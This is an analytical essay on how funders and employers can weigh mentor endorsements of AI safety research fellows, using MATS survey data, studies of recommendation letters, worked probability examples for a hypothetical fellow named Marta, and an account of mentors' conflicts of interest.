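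An employer might take years to become familiar with a new mentor, who has only one or two fellows per cohort, some of whom go elsewhere. Very few employers will have met a fellow of a mentor who joined this summer. In winter 2023–24, 16 of the 23 MATS mentors were new to the program. Many employers will have met someone trained by Nanda, who has had about 60 fellows so far, equal to nearly a tenth of the 631 alumni MATS counted in August 2026.

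A shortage of familiar mentors doesn't explain everything the employers reported. An employer who trusted every mentor in the field would still need someone to supervise new hires, which takes much more than mentoring a fellow for 12 weeks with help from MATS's staff. Many willing mentors also aren't senior. Kidd said fellows often mentor in other programs during their extension or soon after the main program. They may do it well, but few could run a team at a lab.

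Mentoring fellows also takes up researchers' time. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said that mentoring an additional fellow would take time away from their own projects. The program had only 23 mentors, so this was all but one of those who answered. Even so, MATS reported that its mentors would have preferred more fellows than it had money to admit, so the number of places that winter depended on funding as well as on mentors' time.

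There is probably a shortage of supervisors, then, and also a shortage of mentors whose references employers can interpret. The second shortage is the one that matters to someone reading an endorsement, but it is an inference, because nobody seems to have asked employers how many mentors' standards they know.

### How a few people's judgments spread

When employers and funders trust only a small group of mentors, that group's tastes influence many careers. The twelve advisors for winter 2024–25 helped decide who would train 77 people. Rocket and colleagues put the whole field at about 500 technical researchers a year earlier, and worried that a program with some 60 fellows could steer the field by accident. If most advisors undervalue a kind of research, fewer people train in it, and fewer become the senior researchers whom MATS later asks for advice. Using 30 advisors instead of twelve reduces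 any one person's influence, but helps less if they all learned the same ideas about good research from each other.

Endorsements from the same stream also tend to be right or wrong together. In the Anthropic researchers' stream, applicants apply to all the mentors at once, and co-mentors attend project meetings, so a fellow's main mentor and co-mentor have probably seen much of the same work and discussed it with each other. By a standard formula, when *n* equally reliable references have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent references. If *r* were 0.6, a made-up figure, two references would be only as informative as 1.25 independent ones. A funder would learn more from one of the mentors and someone who had worked with the fellow elsewhere than from both mentors.

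A second opinion from outside the stream may be less independent than it looks. Kidd explained that MATS wanted to understand how Open Philanthropy made funding decisions and build a better version of the process, so it formed its selection committee from experts the funder consulted or would consult. If Coefficient Giving asks an outside expert about Marta's proposal today, that expert may be one of the people who approved her mentor. An expert who gave the mentor a 9 will probably be inclined to believe what he says about her. The funder should ask whether the expert has read Marta's work or is relying on the mentor's reputation.

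Good candidates without a familiar mentor can go unnoticed. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships this year. MATS takes about 300 a year, so more than four fifths of them will come from other programs. The paper also warns that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants (a figure from the author's unpublished research), that reviewers have little time for each application, and that promising people may miss out for quite random reasons. Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. That policy is sensible for a program with limited places, but it makes rejection by MATS much weaker evidence about a person than acceptance.

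Suppose MATS had turned Marta down and she had joined SPAR instead, with one of the capable mentors MATS had no room for. She does the same afternoon's work, finds the same flaw in the test set, and her mentor writes the same sentence about her. The funder has never heard of him and discounts what he says, which is reasonable for his praise. But if the funder then ranks Marta below a MATS fellow with a similar proposal, she is penalizing Marta for having an unfamiliar mentor, which is almost no evidence of how good a researcher Marta is.

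## Finding out what the mentor saw and what the rating means

Even a well-chosen mentor may have seen very little of a fellow's work. Rocket and colleagues report that in the ten-week winter 2023–24 program, the median fellow said their mentor spent 2 hours a week communicating with them. The mean was 3 hours, because some mentors gave far more time than most.

### The hours behind a rating

MATS asked mentors to rate their fellows about five weeks in, halfway through that program. A typical rating was therefore based on about 10 hours of contact, and the mean was 15. A fellow working 40 hours a week would have done 200 hours of research by then, so 10 hours of contact was 5% of that time. MATS now tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. At that minimum, contact over a 12-week program would total 12 hours.

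These estimates leave out any time a mentor spent alone reading code or drafts, which would add a lot in some streams. They also don't separate individual meetings from group ones. If Marta's mentor meets her and her two teammates together for two hours a week and the three of them speak equally, he hears her for about 40 minutes a week at most, or a little over three hours by the halfway point.

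Mentors have differed greatly in how closely they followed a project. One fellow had a remote mentor who, in the last two or three weeks, met them once a week for 20 to 30 minutes and gave almost no help by message. Another fellow's mentor read their updates daily, sent ideas several times a week and helped write the paper. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that mentors who gave alumni less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. A fellow with a busy mentor may therefore get both less help and a less informed reference.

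The number of hours a mentor spent with a fellow doesn't show what the mentor looked at. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that around half of fellows said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of the project, while the other half had mentors who also discussed implementation details. Mentors who spent more time with their fellows were no more likely to go into those details, so a mentor who met a fellow for four hours a week may never have looked at her code.

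### What a mentor can see in that time

Execution is the easiest quality to observe. A fellow says what she will do next, and a week later the mentor sees whether she did it and whether the result holds up. Halfway through the fellowship, he has checked her work this way about five times. He has also heard her explain her work each time, so he knows how well she communicates.

A mentor who learns about the work mostly through conversation can confuse these two qualities. One winter mentor thought one or two of their fellows were "hidden talents" whose poor communication kept them from being great researchers. This mentor noticed the talent, but a mentor with less time might have concluded that the fellows were weak.

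Choosing a direction is much harder to observe, because a fellow may do it only once in a program and rarely does it alone. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows had full control over their research direction. Another quarter took a project from a list or received one from their mentor, and the rest were somewhere in between. The following winter, mentors most commonly "shaped" the choice. One winter fellow said their mentor's advice on directions was so consistently good that they would have done far less valuable research on their own. A mentor who has guided a fellow to a promising project can easily give the fellow too much credit for it.

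Some mentors do see fellows make several such choices. In a discussion of *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, MATS explained that some mentors put less emphasis on results and encourage fellows to change direction often, so that the fellows develop better taste. Praise for a fellow's taste is stronger evidence from one of these mentors than from someone who gave her a finished plan.

A mentor can judge how a fellow recovers from a failed project only if the project fails early enough for the fellow to start again. Most projects have not progressed that far in five weeks. Fellows from the winter cohort who continued into the extension phase told MATS that they had only just begun to build momentum during the ten weeks of the main program. At the halfway point, a mentor may therefore be unable to tell whether a fellow would cope well with failure or give up.

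Suppose Marta noticed the formatting quirk in her test set in week eight. A rating given halfway through the fellowship would not reflect this. Her mentor would have heard about the quirk at the next meeting, perhaps as something the team had found, and he would know who had noticed it only if he asked or someone told him. After an extension of 6 or 12 months, he would have had more chances to see her choose a direction or recover from a failure, although mentors are usually less involved during extensions.

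### The ratings MATS mentors gave

Rocket and colleagues published average ratings for both cohorts. The mentors used scales from 1 to 10, with descriptions for some of the numbers. "Theory of change" means a fellow's account of how the research would make AI safer.

| Quality | Meaning of 5 | Meaning of 10 | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (technical skill) | Average for a researcher in the field | World class | 7.0 | 7.4 |
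| Breadth (knowledge of other agendas) | – | Fluent in any major alignment organization's agenda | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Taste | Knows when stuck, but may not find a better direction | Could lead a research team | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | Has a rough model of the risks | Has a strong model that guides the research | – | 7.0 |
| Support for continuing | Summer: on the fence; winter: moderately prefers it | Summer: very disappointed if it stopped; winter: very strongly in favor | 8.1 | 8.1 |

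In the same evaluation, mentors thought that 23 of the 56 winter fellows could get an offer from an AI lab's safety team within a year, that 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference in that time, and that 9 could found a new safety research organization. These answers separate fellows better than the support scores do. If a mentor tells a funder that Marta could get a lab offer, she shares that rating with about 41% of the cohort, whereas 77% were thought able to write a conference paper.

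These figures date from early 2024 and may not describe today's fellows or mentors. Mentors have since rated three more cohorts, from winter 2024–25 to winter 2025–26, and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses those ratings to study admissions. It has no ratings for the summer 2026 cohort, whose program was still running when MATS did the analysis. The newer ratings have four headings, which don't include taste, the earlier heading that came closest to measuring whether a fellow could set a direction.

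MATS regards these mentor ratings as the right benchmark for selecting people who will perform well. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares them with the grades reviewers give fellows' research plans, and suggests that the grades are "essentially noise" if they match neither the mentors' ratings nor later publications. But a mismatch with the ratings could also mean that the mentors were wrong, or that the reviewers noticed something in the plan that the mentors had missed in an hour of conversation a week.

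### Lenient mentors or strong fellows

The support scores show signs of leniency, a rater's tendency to score everyone high. In summer 2023, mentors gave 18% of fellows a 10 and 28% a 9. Only 6% got less than 7. An 8 would have put Marta in the lower 54% of that cohort, though a funder who heard that score would probably think she had done very well. One commenter on the retrospective argued that people usually treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so MATS had in effect reported that 6% of fellows failed, rather than that 94% succeeded.

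Leniency makes a high score less useful. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 30 of 100 fellows can do good research alone. Strict mentors give a 9 or 10 to 20 of those 30 and to 10 of the other 70, so two thirds of the fellows with top scores can do good research alone. Lenient mentors give a 9 or 10 to 29 of the 30 and to 58 of the other 70, so only a third of the fellows with top scores can, barely more than the 30% in the whole group. A score below 9 from a lenient mentor is very informative, however, because only one of the 13 fellows who get one can do good research alone.

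The wording of the scales changed between the two cohorts, which gives a rough test of how closely mentors followed it. A 5 for support meant that the mentor was undecided in summer, but in winter it meant a moderate preference for the fellow to continue. An equally enthusiastic mentor should therefore have given a lower number in winter, but the average stayed at 8.1. The taste scale changed in the other direction. If mentors saw the same winter wording that fellows saw for their self-ratings, a fellow who could typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently was a 7 in summer and an 8 in winter. Scores near that level should have risen by about a point for the same ability, but the average rose by only 0.1.

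Many mentors may pick a number by feel and pay little attention to its definition. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the winter fellows deserved more support and had worse taste, by just enough to hide both changes. The test is weak, though, because most of the winter mentors were new to MATS.

The main rival explanation is that the fellows were good. MATS had admitted 15% of applicants, and an honest mentor might think almost all the fellows deserved support. Their better results on the programming test fit this explanation. But admission only shows that they were better than other applicants, whereas the depth scale compares them with researchers already in the field. An average of 7.4 would put the typical fellow well above the average researcher, although 48% of the cohort were still students. Mentors also tended to rate fellows higher than the fellows rated themselves,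 which could be due to the mentors' leniency or the fellows' modesty.

The MATS staff's view after summer 2023 was less favorable than the mentors' scores. They thought some fellows were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that MATS could have identified these fellows from their applications. The staff didn't say how many fellows they meant, so they may have meant only the few whom mentors had also scored low.

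The fellows' later publications are a loose check on the mentors' forecasts. Of the 18 extension fellows who responded to MATS about ten months after the ratings, around 75% had published their work in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS says in one place that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but in another that a conference accepted 57% of the published work, which would be about 43% of the total. Either figure is below the 77% whom mentors thought capable of a first-author paper at a top conference, even though it counts less prestigious papers and covers only fellows who got into the extension.

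The forecasts look more accurate over a longer period. In MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, seven of the ten respondents from the winter cohort and its extension reported a paper at a top conference. The cohort had 63 people, though, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. The mentors were probably too optimistic about what fellows would publish within a year, but less wrong about what fellows could eventually do.

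The cohort was probably strong, and the scoring was probably lenient. If a funder has enough money for every fellow who is good enough, an average score from a strong cohort may be sufficient. But if she can fund only one of five fellows and all of them scored 8 or 9, the scores barely help her choose.

Comparing scores from different mentors is harder still. Rocket and colleagues warned in 2023 that each mentor had their own standards and priorities. A mentor who saves 9s and 10s for obvious cases may give a 7 to a fellow he is excited about, while another gives a 9 to everyone who works hard. In winter 2023–24, mentors at the companies building the most advanced models gave their fellows an average of 7.3 for motivation to achieve good AI outcomes, compared with 8.0 from other mentors. MATS thought the company mentors were probably both stricter and working with less motivated fellows.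 A commenter thought the difference was mostly in the fellows. Settling this would require both kinds of mentor to rate the same people.

### Problems that fellows hide

Mentors can also miss problems because fellows don't tell them. MATS has acknowledged since 2023 that fellows "can feel disincentivized from revealing problems that they are experiencing" because a mentor's opinion affects extensions and grants. Fellows also have reason to protect a good reference. In the 2025 alumni survey, 21 of the 123 respondents named a reference from their mentor as one of the ways MATS had helped them. MATS gives no estimate of how many fellows hide problems.

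When a fellow hides a problem from their mentor, the mentor's rating can be too high or too low. One winter fellow was almost constantly short of sleep, and realized it while talking to a research manager. A mentor who didn't know this might have blamed slow progress on a lack of ability. But if a fellow doesn't mention that a teammate fixed her code, the mentor will rate her too high. Errors in the fellow's favor are probably more common, because fellows have more reason to hide facts that would lower their rating.

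In summer 2023, MATS had five coaches who kept what fellows told them from mentors and other evaluators. 49 of the 60 fellows used the service at least once. Fellows could get help safely, but MATS decided that strict confidentiality was wasting useful information. From the next cohort it relied mainly on research managers, who pass a summary of their meetings to the mentor if the fellow consents. One winter mentor said they learned from these reports about small problems and dissatisfaction they would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all. Another liked having a check on anything their fellow didn't say directly.

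Research managers solve only part of the problem, because fellows still influence what the mentor hears. One research manager at MATS used to let fellows edit the written reports before they went to the fellows' mentor, Ethan Perez. A cautious fellow who knows that her research manager reports to her mentor may hide a problem from both. If Marta's mentor says that she had no difficulties, a funder should ask whether he heard that from Marta, from her research manager, or from neither.

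### What to ask the mentor

A funder or employer can learn much of this in a short call with the mentor. Most mentors will remember the answers, and a mentor can include them in an endorsement without being asked.

1. How many hours a week did you spend with her, how much of that was one-to-one, and did you read her code or drafts? A mentor who met her only in a group may know the project much better than he knows her.
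2. Which tasks did you see her do herself? An account of one experiment, including what went wrong and who noticed, is more useful than a list of her strengths.
3. Who chose the project, and who decided on any later changes of direction? If the mentor did both, his praise for her taste needs an example.
4. How many fellows have you supervised? It helps to ask about students and junior colleagues too, if he is comparing her with them.
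5. Where does she rank among them, and what did the people above her do better? A mentor who gives everyone a 9 still has to put someone second.

An employer needs the fourth answer to interpret the fifth. If a mentor's fellows are a random sample of all fellows and he ranks them correctly, the one he ranks *k*th out of *n* will on average be better than a fraction (*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1) of all fellows. The best of two is better than 67% on average, and so is the second of five. The best of ten is better than 91%. "The best fellow I've had" therefore means little from a mentor who has had two. Mentors don't choose fellows at random, so an employer should adjust these figures if she knows that a mentor attracts unusually strong applicants.

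Suppose the funder who received the email about Marta calls her mentor with these questions. The mentor says he chose the project, met the three fellows together for two hours a week, and read their code twice. He remembers the formatting quirk and knows that Marta found it, because he asked the team at the time. He has supervised five fellows and ranks her second, behind someone who, in the third week, proposed a project that turned out to be better. When the funder asks whether Marta has ever proposed a project of her own, he says she hasn't, and that he never gave her the chance.

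## Deciding how far a reference should move the estimate

Before calling Marta's mentor, the funder had a rough estimate of how likely a typical fellow is to manage six months of research alone. Researchers have measured how well references predict later performance for doctoral students, medical students and job applicants. Alignment fellows differ from all of these groups, so the results can only suggest roughly how far the call should move the funder's estimate.

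### References for students

The broadest evidence comes from *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014), which combined the existing studies of how the strength of students' letters related to their later performance. Letters had a positive but weak correlation with most outcomes. They added some information beyond test scores and earlier grades about who would finish a degree, which depends heavily on motivation. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions*, a review of how universities choose graduate students, describes this gain as minor. The gain was also minor for predicting how faculty would rate a student, and letters had no relation to grades in graduate school.

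These estimates are imprecise. According to NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), no analysis covered more than 16 studies, and most covered five or six. The meta-analysis included only studies whose letters had been scored numerically. Most readers form an overall impression instead, which probably predicts less well. NeoAcademic therefore recommends scoring each letter and averaging the score with the other evidence.

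The letters correlated much more strongly with applicants' personal statements (0.41) than with their verbal and quantitative test scores (0.14 and 0.08). Letters and statements may both reveal qualities that tests miss, such as persistence. But a referee may also have learned the applicant's story from the applicant, in which case the letter partly repeats it.

*Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) is a closer parallel to a fellowship, because most of the referees had supervised the applicant's research. It covers 280 students who started biomedical PhDs at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Each referee had chosen one of five ratings, from "Exceptional" to "Below Average", and 251 students had three ratings. By July 2016, the 78 students with the best average ratings had published an average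 of 1.92 first-author papers, compared with 1.15 and 1.13 in the two lowest-rated groups. Test scores, grades and months of research experience did not predict publications, and neither did half-hour interviews with about five faculty members.

The gap between 1.92 and 1.15 papers is about half a standard deviation, so many students with weaker ratings published more than students with top ratings. Hall and colleagues also found no reliable link between the ratings and who finished the degree, the outcome for which the meta-analysis had the most encouraging results. Each rating averaged three opinions, whereas Marta's funder has one.

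Specific claims may be more useful than general praise. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) reports that very few features of letters predicted students' performance at one medical school. But students a referee had rated "the best" among their peers were more likely to enter an honor society, and students whose letters included a comment that wasn't positive were more likely to finish near the bottom of the class. Testing many features will turn up a few links by chance, so this only modestly supports asking mentors to rank their fellows.

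### Whether a letter describes its writer

Baxter, Brock and colleagues (1981), in *Letters of recommendation*, examined 80 letters about 40 applicants to graduate school. The descriptions barely distinguished one applicant from another, and referees writing about the same applicant did not agree. Aamodt, Bryan and Whitcomb (1993) cite earlier researchers who attributed the poor predictive record of letters partly to the characteristics of their writers and readers.

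Two referees may disagree because they saw different sides of a student, as a physics professor and a laboratory supervisor might, so their disagreement doesn't prove that each letter mainly reflects its writer. Several letters by the same person are more informative, because a reader can compare them to judge how much weight that person's praise deserves.

*Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,320 applications to a leading economics PhD program, with about 20,000 letters from 10,800 referees. Over half of the referees' ratings put the applicant in the top 5% of the referee's comparison group. Referees who wrote several letters were more discriminating, in that their ratings followed applicants' test scores more closely. Applicants rated above their referee's own average were also more likely to enter a top-ten program.

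This supports the preference for calibrated references, though test scores are a poor stand-in for research ability. The referees who wrote several letters were also more prominent economists, so something other than practice at comparing students may have made them more discriminating. Bai and colleagues also found that, after they adjusted for the rank of the PhD program, the combined score from ratings and letters still correlated with getting a job at a top department five or six years later, but test scores no longer did. But only about 4% of the applicants they followed became assistant professors at a top-twenty department, so the result depends on few people.

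An extra paragraph of compliments from a mentor is unlikely to help Marta. In the same data, referees did not write longer letters for the students they rated more highly, and students whose letters had a larger share of positive words were less likely to be admitted.

A mentor's wording could hurt a woman's chances even if he ranks her accurately. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* summarizes research on letters for faculty jobs, which found that writers more often described women as warm and helpful and men as assertive, and expressed more doubts about women. The warm descriptions and some of the doubts were associated with worse hiring outcomes.

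### References for workers

*The Value of Reference Letters* (Abel, Burger and Piraino, 2020) tested references in a South African market for low-skill jobs where few applicants had one. The researchers encouraged 441 unemployed young people to ask a former employer to complete a standard form, and 31% returned it. The researchers then sent 2,050 applications, attaching the form to only some of each person's applications. Employers responded to 6.7% of the applications with a reference and 4.2% of those without.

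The higher response rate shows only that employers believed the references. To check whether the references were accurate, the researchers gave the job seekers a literacy and arithmetic test that employers never saw. Former employers' ratings correlated at about 0.36 with the literacy scores and 0.30 with the arithmetic scores, and they remained informative after accounting for education and school grades. References also helped employers pick better applicants. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the test was associated with a 2.6 percentage point higher chance of a response for applicants with a reference, compared with 0.6 points for those without one.

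About 11% of the forms gave the highest rating in every category. The applicants with these forms had done best on the test, but employers responded to them less often than to those with slightly lower ratings, apparently because they didn't believe the praise. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* describes an experiment in which readers made the opposite error. They knew that letters were exaggerated but still favored the applicants with exaggerated letters. Readers evidently have trouble deciding how much to discount praise, and a funder who doesn't know how Marta's mentor rates other fellows would also be guessing.

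Abel and colleagues did not measure how well anyone did the job afterwards. A former employer can also observe reading and arithmetic more easily than a mentor can observe independent judgment, so correlations of 0.30 to 0.36 may be too high for the question about Marta.

The recruitment consultant John Sullivan cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Aamodt and Williams that found a corrected correlation of 0.29 between references and job performance. The Conversation's *Will checking character references really help you find the best candidate* describes the correlation as small, partly because applicants usually choose their own referees. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Reference Checking* is more positive. It calls reference checks a useful predictor and advises employers to ask about every applicant in the same way, because structure can greatly improve the results.

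### Why references look weaker among selected people

One correction researchers make to such figures is for range restriction. The people a program selects resemble each other more than its applicants do, so any signal of quality correlates less with their later results.

Suppose a reference score correlates at 0.5 with research performance among all applicants, and a program admits the 15% with the best scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation among those admitted is 0.44 times that among all applicants. The correlation after selection is *uR* / √(1 − *R*² + *u*²*R*²), where *R* is the original correlation and *u* is the ratio of the standard deviations. With *R* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.44, the correlation falls to about 0.25. Luck, supervision and the choice of problem now explain a larger share of the differences in results, even though the referees are no worse at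 judging people.

Fellowships select people on tests and applications, before mentors endorse them. This makes fellows more similar in ability, so endorsements predict less among fellows than they would among all applicants, though the reduction is usually smaller than if fellowships selected on the endorsements themselves. Hall and colleagues likewise could study only students their university had admitted, and references might have predicted more among all 1,300 or so who applied each year.

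But people can use range restriction to excuse a poor predictor. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, studied a Vanderbilt University program that admitted students without considering their scores on the GRE, the standard American test for graduate applicants. The students' scores ran from the 1st to the 91st percentile, so selection could not explain why the scores had no association with success in the PhD.

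Researchers can also overcorrect. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that earlier work had overstated how well employers' selection methods predict performance. Their estimates were typically lower by 0.10 to 0.20 on the correlation scale, and structured interviews now rank first. According to Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, they could not revise the earlier figure for reference checks because the original studies reported too little information. The 0.29 from 2005 may therefore be too high by an unknown amount.

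A funder choosing between Marta and four other fellows should use the uncorrected correlation among fellows, because all five candidates are fellows. The correction matters if the funder is comparing Marta with applicants who never went through a selective program.

### Turning an endorsement into a probability

No fellowship seems to have published data linking each mentor's rating to what the fellow did later. MATS has published average ratings and, separately, what its alumni went on to do. The following numbers are therefore invented.

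Suppose that of 100 fellows who have finished a program, 30 could lead independent research within a year. Mentors strongly endorse 27 of those 30 and 42 of the other 70. Of the 69 fellows with strong endorsements, 27 could lead research, so a funder who knows only that a fellow has one should raise her estimate from 30% to 39%.

A signal's likelihood ratio is its frequency among people who have a quality divided by its frequency among people who lack it. Strong endorsements go to 90% of the capable fellows and 60% of the rest, so the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. The funder converts her starting estimate into odds and multiplies them by this ratio. An estimate of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.64, which converts back to 39%.

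Suppose mentors also name the fellows in the top quarter of all those they have supervised, and that this includes 50% of the capable fellows and 14% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is about 3.6, and the estimate rises to about 60%. The ranking carries more information than the endorsement because a mentor can give it to fewer people, though it requires no extra knowledge of the fellow. If a mentor gives both, the funder should use only the ranking, since he would have endorsed everyone in his top quarter anyway.

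A second mentor's strong endorsement raises the estimate to 49% if the two opinions are independent, meaning that among equally capable fellows, one mentor's endorsement makes the other's no more likely. Co-mentors who attended the same meetings rarely satisfy this condition. If the second mentor repeats the first's opinion half the time and judges independently otherwise, two endorsements raise the estimate to only 43%.

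The table applies the same ratios to three different starting estimates.

| What the funder hears | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor declines to give a strong endorsement | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| One strong endorsement | 14% | 39% | 60% |
| Two, from co-mentors who partly repeat each other | 17% | 43% | 64% |
| Two, fully independent | 20% | 49% | 69% |
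| "Top quarter of my fellows" | 28% | 60% | 78% |

The starting estimate matters as much as the endorsement. A funder who thinks only one fellow in ten can lead research should still doubt that a fellow in the top quarter can. If her starting estimate is already based on fellows who got into a selective program, she shouldn't raise it again because Marta got in. The first row applies only if the funder knows the mentor had the chance to endorse the fellow and chose not to.

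These invented mentors are good judges. If ability and ratings both follow bell curves, their statements are about as informative as ratings that correlate at 0.55 to 0.6 with later performance, roughly twice the 2005 figure of 0.29. If the correlation were 0.29 and the same shares of fellows got each kind of praise, a strong endorsement would raise a 30% estimate to about 35%, and a top-quarter ranking would raise it to about 44%.

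Marta's mentor ranked her second of five, which does not put her in the top quarter. Under the same assumptions, and if the other four are typical fellows, her rank raises the estimate to about 40% with the better judge and 35% with the weaker one. The funder may go higher because of the afternoon Marta spent on the formatting quirk, but the mentor probably had that in mind when he ranked her.

### What a program would have to record

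A program could replace the invented numbers with real ones. It would need to save every rating before anyone knows the outcome, along with the exact question asked, the mentor's name, how many fellows they had supervised, and how closely they had followed the work. It would then need to follow every fellow for two or three years, including those without an endorsement and those who ignore alumni surveys. People who don't know the ratings should judge whether each fellow has led research independently. Counting papers would not be enough, because a fellow can publish several while carrying out a mentor's ideas.

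Endorsements affect the outcomes they are supposed to predict. A fellow with an endorsement is more likely to get an extension, which gives them more time to produce good research. Mentors could therefore look like excellent judges even if they had picked fellows at random. A program could reduce this problem by awarding extensions by lottery among borderline applicants and comparing how the endorsed and unendorsed winners do.

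The study would not have to be very large. If one cohort of 100 produced exactly the invented figures, the 95% confidence interval for the strong endorsement's likelihood ratio would run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The interval for the top-quarter ranking would be wider, from about 1.8 to 7, because fewer people receive that ranking. Pooling several cohorts would narrow both intervals. But the ratios would be averages across mentors, most of whom supervise too few fellows for anyone to estimate their individual ratios.

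### Different thresholds for grants and jobs

Whether 39% is high enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. One mistake is supporting someone who can't do the work, and the other is turning away someone who could. If the losses from these mistakes are *C* and *D* respectively, saying yes has the lower expected loss when the probability of success is above *C* / (*C* + *D*).

At the stipend MATS pays in the extension phase, a six-month grant would cost about $46,000. If it fails, the funder loses most of that money and some of her time, but the commitment ends after six months unless she renews it. If she rejects a capable fellow, that person may take a job outside the field. Suppose she considers this loss twice as bad as a failed grant. Her threshold for funding is then 33%, so she would reject a fellow she knew nothing more about (30%) and fund one with a strong endorsement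 (39%).

The threshold depends on how bad the funder considers each mistake. If the two were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and of the statements in the table, only the top-quarter ranking would be enough to reach it. If losing a capable researcher were five times as bad as a failed grant, the threshold would be 17%. The funder would then support fellows by default, and only a mentor's refusal to endorse someone would change her mind. When money is short, the threshold is higher because a failed grant also uses money that the next applicant could have put to use.

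A permanent job requires more confidence. A bad hire uses up scarce supervision and occupies a position that someone else could have filled, and dismissing them is slow and unpleasant. Rejecting a good candidate does less harm if other good candidates have applied. If hiring a bad candidate is three times as bad as rejecting a good one, the threshold is 75%. Even a fellow in the mentor's top quarter, at 60%, falls short. Two fully independent rankings of this kind would raise the estimate to about 85%, but few fellows have worked closely with two experienced mentors on separate projects.

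The employer can instead limit the harm of a mistake by offering a paid trial of a few weeks and basing the permanent offer on how it goes. If the trial makes a wrong yes only as bad as a wrong no, a 50% chance is enough to offer one. Marta's 35% to 40% chance would meet the funder's 33% threshold for the six-month grant, but her mentor's reference alone would not get her the trial.

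## Allowing for what the mentor stands to gain

The estimates for Marta assumed her mentor says what he thinks of her. He may also want something from the decision, and that can affect his answer even if he doesn't lie. A mentor with a stake in a fellow's funding is more likely to remember her good weeks, choose the warmer of two accurate words, and leave out a doubt nobody asked about.

### What mentors hope to get

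Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 mentors why they had taken part and what they got out of it. The most common benefits were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general, and "advancing my particular projects". Of these, only the last gives a mentor a direct interest in what a particular fellow does next.

Far fewer mentors reported progress on their own agendas than had hoped for it. MATS thought that first-time mentors had expected more than a ten-week program could deliver. A disappointed mentor has good reason to want an extension, because the fellow now knows the code and could finish the work in another six months.

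Several mentors described such gains. One said that an interpretability benchmarking project was getting done that otherwise wouldn't have been. Adrià Garriga-Alonso was glad to make progress on ideas he hadn't had time for. Vanessa Kosoy wrote that she "got a researcher hired to work on my research agenda" from the previous cohort. Few people work on an agenda as technical as Kosoy's, so one recruit matters a great deal. Any praise she gave that researcher would also have served her own research, though someone who has to work with a recruit has good reason to want a strong one.

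Other mentors had less at stake. One thought learning to mentor had mattered more than the research, and planned to take two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two. This mentor would lose little if a fellow moved on to something else.

### Which way each interest pushes

| What the mentor wants | Effect on the endorsement | Where it is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| More work on his project | Raises it | Extensions, and grants to continue the project |
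| A finished joint paper | Raises it until the paper is out | Extensions |
| Credit for the fellow's success | Raises it | Jobs and grants elsewhere |
| To be kind | Raises it | Fellows with no other offer |
| To avoid an awkward refusal | Raises it | When the fellow will learn what he said |
| To keep a good fellow on his team | Lowers it for rival employers | Jobs elsewhere |
| A good name with people who will ask again | Makes it more accurate | Funders and employers he often deals with |

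Whether a mentor gains from endorsing a fellow can depend on what she is applying for. If Marta applies for an extension to continue her mentor's project, he gains from praising her. If she applies for a grant to pursue her own idea, he would lose someone who knows his code, so the same praise is more believable. A mentor's refusal to endorse a fellow is also more informative when he would have gained from endorsing her.

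An unfinished paper can make an endorsement worthless as evidence. If mentors strongly endorsed every fellow with whom they had an unfinished paper, an endorsement of one of those fellows would leave the funder's estimate at 30%, instead of raising it to 39% as in the earlier invented example. The funder can ask what the mentor and Marta still have to publish together without accusing him of anything.

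A mentor's desire for credit is harder to observe. When MATS asked mentors about the biggest effect of their mentoring, its example answers included publications and new hires. MATS also tracks where its alumni work, so a mentor whose fellows get jobs probably looks better when he reapplies. This gives him a reason to want every fellow to get a job, whether or not it suits her.

Kindness and awkwardness probably affect more endorsements than ambition does. A mentor who has met a fellow every week for three months won't enjoy refusing her an extension, and in a field this small he will keep running into her. If he wrongly supports the extension, a funder he may never meet bears most of the cost.

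### Why interested praise is vague

Economists call advice cheap talk when the adviser loses nothing by giving it and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much such advice can convey when the adviser and listener want slightly different things. In a version of their example adapted to fellowships, fellows' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The mentor knows Marta's quality. The funder doesn't, but wants to match her support to it. The mentor wants her to get the support a fellow 10 points better would deserve, and the funder knows this.

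The mentor can't credibly report an exact score. If the funder believed his scores, he would add 10 to each. She would expect this and subtract 10, so he would add 20. The most informative system that neither would want to abandon has two categories, "weak" for fellows below 30 and "strong" for everyone above. The funder treats a weak fellow as a 15 and a strong one as a 65, the middle of each range. If a fellow's score is exactly 30, the mentor wants the funder to treat it as a 40. Since 15 and 65 are equally far from 40, either word serves him equally well. He prefers "strong" for a better fellow and "weak" for a worse one, so he uses both words honestly, but "strong" covers 70% of all fellows.

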